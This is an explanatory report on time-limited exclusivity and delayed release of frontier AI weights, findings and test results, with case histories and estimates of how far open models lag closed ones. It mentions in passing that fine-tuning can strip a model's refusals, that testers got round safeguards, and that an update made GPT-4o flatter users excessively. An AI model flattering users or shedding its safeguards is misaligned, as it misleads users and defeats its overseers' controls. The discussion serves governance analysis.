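# Time-limited exclusivity and delayed disclosure in the governance of frontier AI

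## What is disclosed late, and how is a delay designed?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and a small number of companies build them. Each company decides what outsiders may see and use. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models but keeps the models themselves on servers it controls, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have put models online for anyone to download. Under delayed disclosure, a developer withholds something from the public and publishes it only after a set time or event, as the developer has promised or a law requires. The wait is called the exclusivity period, and during it only the developer, or people it selects, may use or see what is withheld.

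Delayed disclosure appeals mostly to people who dislike both permanent secrecy and immediate publication. Secrecy leaves a few firms in sole control of a powerful technology, while publication makes it available to everyone, including people who would misuse it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treats this tension between concentrated power and risk as the core of any release decision. Whether delay eases this tension depends largely on what the developer withholds.

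### Weights, findings and test results

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. They can also train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), which changes its behaviour and can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Open weights are weights that anyone may download. People often call models with open weights "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, keeps that term for releases that also include the training data and code.

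Using a model takes hardware as well as the weights file. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 before the price of servers. Most people therefore use even open models on someone else's computers. Under hosted access, those computers belong to the developer, and users send requests and get answers without receiving the weights.

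A developer can also withhold research findings, such as how it trained the model, what code it used and which ideas worked. A rival who reads them still has to find the chips and do the training, but can skip much of the search for a method. Solaiman notes that developers hold such material back because of concerns about competition, intellectual property and misuse. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that management held some papers for up to six months and blocked others altogether.

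Evaluation data are the results of tests on a model, together with the methods and records behind them. They show what the model can do and what happened when testers tried to get past its safeguards. Nobody can run or rebuild a model from them, but a buyer can use them to compare products, and a regulator or journalist can use them to check the developer's claims. Part of this material doesn't exist yet on launch day. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes fixed documents, such as the technical report on a model, from the logs that build up as people use it, and notes that traditional frameworks for software openness rarely if ever cover the logs. Because the logs keep growing after launch, a single publication date for test results would miss most of them.

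Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that shape every answer), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Each can be more or less open independently. Meta, for example, published Llama's weights but not its training data. A rule that "the model" must become open after a year therefore specifies very little, because a developer could publish the weights immediately, test results after three months and training data never.

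### Why published weights stay published

A developer that hosts a model can still intervene after launch. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can monitor use, limit the rate of use, detect odd activity, cut off a user, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or shut the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. Deleting the original does not affect the copies, and a safer version reaches only those who choose to install it. Licences are a weak substitute for this control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta's licence forbade military use, yet its models allegedly served Chinese military purposes.

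Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe an asymmetry in which a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This is the basic argument for waiting, since a developer can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release.

Delaying the release of a model's weights also delays the benefits to users. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats an earlier list of five properties that set downloadable models apart, and a delay postpones all five. Two are the developer's inability to withdraw access and to monitor use. The other three are broader access, greater freedom to customise, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally, which are what users want open weights for.

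Hosting a model gives its developer more control than releasing the weights, but less protection than the word "closed" suggests. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds that a determined group may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, or train an imitation on the hosted model's answers.

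Solaiman's gradient of release orders the options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API (access through code, which allows more research than a chat page), downloadable, and fully open, where outsiders get every component. Towards the open end, audits and outside research become easier and control becomes harder. Staged release differs from the other five levels because it describes change over time, while they describe what outsiders can access at one moment. Solaiman classifies each system by how it was first released, so GPT-2 still counts as staged even though anyone can download it today. A description of a delay needs to include the model's starting level, its next level, and what moves it from one to the other.

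### The choices in a delay

Anyone who writes a delay into a promise, contract or law has to decide seven things. If they leave one out, the developer usually decides it later.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| What comes out | Weights, research findings or evaluation data; in full, or with passages removed (redaction) |
| When the clock starts | End of training, first internal use, or public launch |
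| How long it runs | A fixed term, or a term that varies with the model's capabilities |
| What ends it (the trigger) | A date, an event, or a safety finding |
| Who has access meanwhile | Nobody outside, regulators, vetted testers, or users of a hosted version |
| Who may extend it | Nobody, the developer, a regulator, or an independent panel |
| What happens on default | Nothing, a penalty, or publication by a third party that holds a copy |

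The choice of starting point can move the end of a delay by months. If a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, finishes training a model in January 2027, lets its own staff use it from February, and launches a hosted version in August, a twelve-month delay on releasing the weights would end in January, February or August 2028, depending on which event starts the clock.

Public launch is the easiest of these to observe, but some models may never be launched. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it, and describe companies using their best models to write code and speed up research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research.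 Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. This is a small sample of opinion, but if the half who expected internal use are right, a clock that starts at launch would never start for the models that matter most.

The earlier starting points also have problems. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems change continuously because no customers demand stable versions. Larkfield could therefore argue that training never quite ended. First internal use is better defined, but only Larkfield can see when it happens. Lawmakers already disagree about whether internal use counts. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, explicitly covers it, while a bill in the US Congress provides for enforcement only once a developer releases a system externally.

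Solaiman finds no standard length for the period, and says only that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. The end of the period is also unclear. Commey distinguishes the day a developer releases weights from the day a given group can use them, which depends on hardware and skill. A cloud company might run Larkfield's model within hours, while a small hospital's security team might need months.

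Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, warn that each additional recipient of a model's weights raises the chance of a leak and makes its source harder to trace. This matters during a delay, which often exists so that outside testers can examine the model. Giving testers hosted access instead of a copy of the weights reduces the risk but somewhat limits what they can examine.

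Whether the promise to publish means anything depends on who can extend the delay and what happens if Larkfield defaults. If Larkfield alone can extend the delay, it isn't bound by its promise, but if nobody can, it has to publish even after an alarming discovery. Larkfield might also refuse to publish when the delay ends, or go bankrupt before then. Commey's model of release policies assumes that the laboratory can commit to its announced timing. Although reasonable in a model, this is a strong assumption in practice.

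### A date, an event or a safety finding

Suppose Larkfield chooses 1 August 2028 as its publication date. Users and rivals can plan around it, and nobody has to decide on the day whether to publish. In May, testers discover that a fine-tuned version of the model is very good at finding exploitable flaws in hospital software. Unless someone has the power to extend the delay, Larkfield will still publish in August, with the hospitals unprepared.

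Suppose instead that Larkfield publishes when it retires the model from its hosted service. This suits Larkfield commercially, since by then it has little left to earn from the model. But Larkfield decides when to retire it, and could keep the service running for a handful of customers to avoid publishing. The May discovery again changes nothing, except perhaps by accident. An event outside Larkfield's control would be harder to manipulate. One candidate is a rival's release of an equally capable open-weight model, because malicious users can then use the unrestricted model instead of the restricted ones, as Gipiškis and colleagues note. Somebody would still have to decide what "equally capable" means, since a model can match Larkfield's at chemistry but be much worse at hacking.

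If the trigger is a safety finding, Larkfield publishes only after independent testers conclude that releasing the weights would add little danger. The May discovery now does stop publication, but the test is hard to get right. Tse and colleagues argue that testers must assess what a well-resourced attacker could make of the weights, not just the model as shipped, because a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training. The same model could reasonably pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. They add that existing evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are. A lenient test would therefore certify dangerous weights for release, and a strict one might never produce a pass, in which case the weights would stay secret permanently even though no one decided that they should.

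A finding can also pause a release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers suspend or postpone a release when a model crosses a defined danger threshold, pending re-evaluation. Combined with a date, this gives Larkfield a default of publishing in August 2028 and puts the burden on whoever wants to stop it. This seems the sturdiest arrangement, provided the suspension expires unless someone renews it with fresh evidence.

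### Neighbouring arrangements

Under delayed disclosure, outsiders can expect publication at a known time or on a known condition, even if the developer makes no further decision. This is one way to distinguish it from "staged" and "restricted" release, though people often use the three terms interchangeably.

Staged release means releasing a model in steps, to more people or in more capable versions, with time between steps to observe the effects. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a version that starts with hosted access, with the developer releasing the weights later if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed a longer sequence, with research papers and the architecture first, then hosted access, then weights. Neither scheme has a deadline, so the developer may stop at any step without breaking a promise.

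Vetted access limits use to approved people, usually through a hosted service that the developer can monitor and withdraw. It can last indefinitely, and becomes part of a delayed disclosure only when it comes with a date or condition for wider publication. Commey models one such arrangement, a defender-first window in which selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets it at a scheduled time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) likewise favours staggering access over withholding it entirely, for dual-use models that are otherwise safe enough to deploy.

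Permanent secrecy involves no later disclosure, and at its extreme, Solaiman notes, outsiders don't know that the system exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes public reports from non-public reports to regulators. A developer could be required to give its test results to the regulator on the first day and to the public a year later. If it only has to report to the regulator, the public still faces permanent secrecy.

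### Three aims that pull apart

People defend delays on grounds of safety, competition and accountability. Safety means time to test a model, repair it and prepare for its misuse. Competition has two opposing meanings here, because a developer usually means protecting its lead as a reward for what it spent building the model, while a competition authority means letting rivals catch up. Accountability means that outsiders can check what a developer says and hold it responsible for what it does.

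Larkfield's test report shows how safety, competitive advantage and accountability can conflict. The company launches its hosted model in August 2027 and withholds the full report for a year. The report explains step by step how testers got round the safeguards, so the delay improves safety by giving Larkfield time to close those gaps. The report also shows the model losing to a competitor's on several tasks, and keeping this from buyers helps Larkfield's lead but hurts both the competitor and the buyers. This motive is plausible. *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, from Sherwood News, reports that former DeepMind researchers said the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. Accountability suffers most, because for a full year people rely on a model whose safety claims nobody outside can check. British lawmakers made roughly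 this complaint when they alleged a "breach of trust" over a late Gemini safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

Larkfield could split the report, publishing scores and conclusions at launch and delaying only the attack instructions. That would keep most of the safety benefit and restore most of the accountability. But Larkfield would lose its commercial advantage, so it would have a reason to label as much of the report as it can "attack instructions".

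## What happened when developers released weights late?

Developers have been releasing weights late since 2019, always by choice. In one case, the developer announced a release date and met it. More often, developers gave a vague period or decided as they went along. Their motives vary from fear of misuse to what looks like ordinary product scheduling.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user types. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and was unusually fluent for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model on 5 November, under a lightly modified MIT licence, which permits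 almost any use. The full model's weights came 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count.

When OpenAI withheld the larger GPT-2 models in February, it set no end date and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. Meanwhile it watched for misuse, built a detector for machine-written text, and shared the larger models with researchers at four institutions. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by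 November.

The Cornell scores show how releasing in steps can help a developer judge the risk of the next release. Most of the gain in credibility had already come with the 774-million-parameter version, so OpenAI had some reason to think that the last step would add little danger. It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. Misuse may have been rare because OpenAI waited, or because the model wasn't good enough to be much use to propagandists.

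On 22 August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Anyone could therefore download a substitute more than ten weeks before OpenAI released the original.

### Stable Diffusion and Kimi K3

Stability AI intended to publish the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, soon after a period of testing, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release in August 2022. The company had shared the weights with researchers, so there were many possible sources. It published them officially the same month, under a licence that allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses. Because publication was so close, the leak made little difference. A similar leak in the first month of a year-long delay would have eliminated most of the delay.

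Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, delayed releasing weights for almost as long without trouble. It opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and the model's download page, *Kimi-K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), displayed a countdown to 27 July. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) records that the weights appeared that day. This is the clearest case of a developer naming a release date and meeting it, though the delay was only eleven days.

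The wait was also too short for much research into a model's effects, but it made Moonshot the only seller of K3 during the days when interest was highest. Some of that advantage probably lasted, because the weights fill 1.56 terabytes and, as Commey notes, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run them. Moonshot has also used licence terms to benefit from large users. The licence for its earlier K2 model required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently.

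### xAI and the Grok models

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made more promises about late release than any other developer here, and its record has got worse with each model. It launched its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. On 11 March 2024, less than two weeks after suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, Musk said that xAI would open Grok that week. The weights and code came out on 17 March under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, as Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted at the time. Futurism puts the wait at roughly four months.

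xAI's announcement described the released weights as a model trained on a large amount of text and "not fine-tuned for any particular task", so they differed from the chatbot people had been using. Users who wanted Grok's conversational behaviour had to train the model further, on hardware with about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory.

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said that, as a general rule, the company would open the previous model once the new one was mature and stable. For Grok 2, he said, that would probably be within a few months. Only xAI could judge when Grok 3 met that condition. The release took six months, and by then xAI had also launched Grok 4. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reproduces Musk's post, which said that Grok 2.5, the company's best model of 2024, "is now open source" and that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months".

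The new licence was much narrower than Apache 2.0. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, research and non-commercial use were free, but commercial users had to follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody could use the model to develop or train other large AI models. Anyone who redistributed it had to add the words "Powered by xAI". Unlike with Grok 1, xAI released the finished, fine-tuned model, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists no base weights (the weights before fine-tuning), training data or training code.

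Few people seem to have wanted Grok 2 by August 2025, because after a year's delay they had newer open models to choose from. The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, lists a requirement of eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. It has shown fewer than 8,000 downloads in a month, and none of the hosting companies that work with the site offered the model.

The six months from August 2025 ended in February 2026. Early that month, Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would open-source Grok 3, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had bought xAI less than a week earlier.

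xAI very probably missed its deadline for releasing Grok 3's weights, and there is no clear sign that it published them afterwards. In September 2026 xAI listed nine projects on GitHub, and the only model among them was Grok 1. This is weak evidence by itself, because xAI released Grok 2 on Hugging Face and never added it to the GitHub list. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of an online discussion from no later than July 2026, describes the deadline as missed and the model as still proprietary, but it is hardly an authoritative source. LLM Reference's *xAI*, an automatically compiled catalogue, counted seven open xAI models in October 2026. These might include Grok 3, but the catalogue's overview does not identify them.

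If so, commercial value is a poor explanation. By September 2026 xAI was selling Grok 4.7, and Grok 3 was more than a year and a half old. Publishing Grok 3 would have taken some staff time and perhaps revealed a little about how xAI builds models. Withholding it was easier still, since Musk had attached no consequence to missing the date. His promise also did not specify a licence, so xAI could have kept it with terms as narrow as Grok 2's, or narrower.

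### OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Spark

OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It released both under a permissive licence on the day it announced them, but it had been promising an open model since March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first moved the release from June to later in the summer. In July he postponed it again, without a new date, so that the company could run more safety tests, pointing out that it could not take weights back once they were out. An open-ended delay for safety can become permanent, but this one ended about three and a half weeks later, when OpenAI released the models.

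Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, roughly the test that Tse and colleagues recommend for open weights. The fine-tuned model was still less capable in those areas than o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling and had rated below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI used this result as part of its case for releasing gpt-oss.

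OpenAI thus published a weaker model and kept the stronger one closed, whereas a timer would have opened the stronger one later. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI controls access to o3 but not to gpt-oss. OpenAI also made a better comparison, with the open models that people could already download, and concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what those models offered in biology without moving the frontier much.

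Meta's plans were less settled in 2026. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company planned to open versions of its next models eventually, after keeping some pieces proprietary and checking that they posed no new level of risk. *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, a coding model, as a hosted service on 5 August. Five days later Meta promised to publish the weights "in the next few weeks", in the words of Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay the same day. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) summarises his reasons: a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and America needed an answer to Chinese open models.

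These arguments for publishing don't explain why Meta waited. If anything, they count against waiting, since Moonshot had released K3 two weeks earlier. The delay of a few weeks grew to more than nine. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would ever open that model.

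Meta released the promised weights on 15 October, 71 days after the hosted launch, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the promised model, though it was not an exact copy of the hosted version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the open version received additional safety training and met the company's own thresholds for release. Meta could plausibly have spent the extra weeks on this work.

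Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is free for many developers but limits commercial use. Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it described as "available soon". That order is hard to defend on safety grounds, because outsiders could have pointed out a serious problem while Meta was still able to postpone the weights if the report had come first. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that by the time of the release Meta also had a stronger product, Muse Wonder, which it was keeping proprietary.

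### Retired models

Some users want developers to publish a model's weights when they stop offering it. The best-known campaign concerned GPT-4o, which many people had used as a companion or writing partner. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after protests, and removed it again in February 2026. Some protesters asked for the weights so that they could run the model themselves, but OpenAI withdrew the model without releasing them.

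Users can reasonably complain when a developer stops selling a model they built habits and sometimes businesses around. Researchers also lose the ability to repeat earlier experiments. But a model can be commercially obsolete and still dangerous. Attackers can use its weights to develop tricks that also work on its successors, which often share its design and training data. A developer also cannot recall weights it has released. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and it reversed the change within days. It could not have done this for people running that version on their own machines.

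In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of those it used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value some users place on particular models, research on older systems, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It did not promise to publish the weights, so the policy counts as permanent secrecy under the definition used here.

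The backup still has some value, because nobody can publish weights that a developer has deleted. Anthropic could later change its mind and release the weights, or a law could require it to. But Anthropic promised to keep them only for as long as the company exists, so the promise gives no protection in a bankruptcy, when an outside copy would be most useful.

It is also not always clear when a model has been retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offered it to paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it within days. A rule requiring developers to publish a model's weights at retirement would have to specify which of these counts as retirement.

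### How well voluntary timers held

| Model | Announced or hosted | Weights public | Wait | What the developer had promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 264 days | A public review after six months |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | August 2022 | 12 days, ended by a leak | Publication soon, after testing |
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | About 4 months | Nothing at launch; "this week" in March |
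| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | About a year | Once Grok 3 was stable |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | No clear sign of release | More than 18 months | "About 6 months" from August 2025 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | August 2025 | None after launch | An open model by summer, then postponed for tests |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 11 days | 27 July 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | October 2026 | 71 days | "The next few weeks" |

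Moonshot gave an exact date and met it, while Meta overran a vague period and xAI apparently let one lapse. Moonshot's exact date may be a sign that it intended to publish more than a cause of the release, since a developer that fully intends to publish can easily name a day. Moonshot's promised delay was also by far the shortest, and its business already depended on open models.

xAI and Meta both waited until they had something newer to sell, which suggests that the arrival of a successor was the real trigger. If so, a voluntary timer protects a developer's lead for about as long as the developer finds that lead valuable. Moonshot is the exception, since it opened its best model almost at once. Grok 3 suggests that a successor isn't enough either, because by 2026 xAI had several and still apparently did not publish.

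Commey compares the timing of five releases, including GPT-2, gpt-oss and Kimi K3, but warns that five cases are too few to show how common any release practice is. The selection is probably also skewed, because people remember Musk's promise, which millions saw, but a smaller company could drop a similar one without many people noticing. By September 2026, such promises were common enough that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gave them a separate label, "Weights promised, not shipped", in its chart of leading models. Commey proposes recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access begins, when its weights are published, and when a particular group can use them. If these records covered every major model, including unfulfilled promises, researchers could calculate how often developers keep such promises.

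Even complete records would not show whether a delay prevented harm, because that depends on what people would have done with the weights if they had been released earlier. Only GPT-2's developer made a serious public effort to look for misuse during the wait. None of these developers has promised a fixed term as long as a year. The longest definite period was xAI's "about 6 months", and there was no penalty for missing it.

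## How long does a lead last without a rule?

A delay keeps a capability from people only until they can get it elsewhere. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for almost nine months, but anyone could download a replication after six. The effect of a three-month or two-year delay therefore depends on the open-closed lag, which is the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones when no rule restricts either. Most estimates of this lag from 2026 fall between two and eight months.

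### Counting the days

The simplest method compares release dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model, the lag is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public.

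Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. It was still the best open model on 3 December, and the passage of time alone had increased the lag to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 two days later.

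The lag therefore grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears, then drops, so figures taken on release day show it at its lowest. Raschka's other release-day figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

If Anthropic had promised to publish Fable 5.1's weights three months after launch, they would have come out on 1 December, nearly four weeks after K3.1 Pro became available as a substitute. The same delay for Claude Fable 5.2 would still have withheld a stronger model than K3.1 Pro. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro.

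Even K3.1 Pro's release date is open to argument. Willison (2026) records in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot opened hosted access on 23 October, which would cut the lag to 52 days. Hosted access gave a substitute to people who only wanted the model's answers, but anyone who wanted to alter the model had to wait for the weights.

An open model can also have a short lag and still score well below the best closed model. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that this matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

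### Why the estimates differ

Several other organisations have estimated the lag. Epoch AI, a research group, compares the best open and closed models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests). Mozilla bases its estimate on data from the evaluator METR about the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. *Open source*, from the news feed AIAIAI.FYI, reports a range from Hugging Face, the platform where most developers publish weights, but doesn't explain how it was calculated.

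Two government bodies run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also covers software, science and mathematics.

| Estimate | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days (K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Ergo) | Single models on one index |
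| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Daily average, January to May |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Length of tasks completed |
| Hugging Face, autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months | Not stated in the news report |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | Hacking tests |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | GLM-5.2 against older closed models |

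The estimates differ partly because of how Epoch averages. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch takes the best open model available and calculates how long before that day the model would have matched the closed frontier. Its average therefore includes the long waits between releases, which Raschka's release-day figures leave out.

Epoch also uses a lenient definition of catching up. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, to see how much chance could move the scores. An open model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it may well be worse, but not clearly worse. When Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rises from four months to six.

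The estimated lead depends at least as much on the choice of test. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than poor hacking.

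Easy tests hide the gap. CAISI measured 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 on one set of school competition mathematics problems, and scores that close to the maximum can't show much difference. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing all models on one fixed set of benchmarks for a related reason: each benchmark suits models from a particular era.

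A single release can also change how large the lead appears. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier in April, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. Until Kimi K3 appeared in July, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

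The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than in 2025, but Epoch AI's figure of four months for early 2026 is slightly longer than its average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems optimistic, since Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

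### Turning months into capability

The same delay withholds more when models are improving quickly. If the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, a delay of *d* months amounts to 14 × *d*/12 points. OpenAI's scores rose at close to that pace, from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year.

A delay can also be measured in hacking skill. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the task length grows by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/4.7 during a delay of *d* months.

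| Delay | Epoch index points | Roughly the distance between | Growth in hacking task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 7 | GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 14 | GPT-4o (November 2024) and Claude Opus 4 | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 28 | GPT-4o (November 2024) and GPT-5.4 Pro | 34 times |

The bottom row is the least reliable. As recently as November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would make two years' growth eightfold instead of 34-fold. The top row uses Epoch's index, whose uncertainty range for GPT-5 alone runs from about 146 to 158 points. That is much wider than the 3.5 points gained in three months, so the index cannot always separate models that close together.

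Epoch's figures for the lag seem inconsistent with a pace of 14 points a year. It found that open models trailed by an average of 8 points and four months, which implies 24 points a year. The most likely explanation is that Epoch measures the two gaps by different standards. It calculates the points gap from best-estimate scores, but the four months come from the lenient test, under which an open model can catch up while still scoring lower. The strict test gives a lag of six months, so a gap of 8 points implies 16 points a year. Epoch puts the points gap somewhere between 7 and 11, and 7 points in six months would be exactly 14 a year.

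An 8-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, so readers who take "four months behind" to mean four months of frontier progress will underestimate the gap.

Progress probably sped up in the autumn of 2026. On the index that Raschka uses, the closed frontier gained less than 14 points between 9 June and the end of August, and more than 31 between then and 3 December. (These points are not comparable with Epoch's.) Two such short periods can't establish a trend, but if the pace has doubled, a six-month delay now withholds as much progress as a one-year delay did before.

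### What the lag leaves out

All of these estimates start at a closed model's public release, although its developer may have used it for months by then. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier, gave its staff a model in February 2027 and launched it in August. If an open model matched it in December, the published lag would be four months, but Larkfield would have had the capability for ten. Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge that they cannot count private models. Moonshot and Z.ai also have models in-house before they publish them, so the private gap between closed and open developers could be longer or shorter than the public one.

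Anthropic's Mythos allows a rare comparison between a withheld model and public ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that Anthropic kept the model from general release because of its hacking ability. CAISI, however, tested a preview version. In one test, models had to build attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Mythos Preview scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. But on a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. A withheld model can be far ahead of the public frontier in one skill and behind it in a closely related one.

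Commey's model of release policies includes theft as one way to obtain a substitute. Theft eliminates the lag for the thief, and no index would record it.

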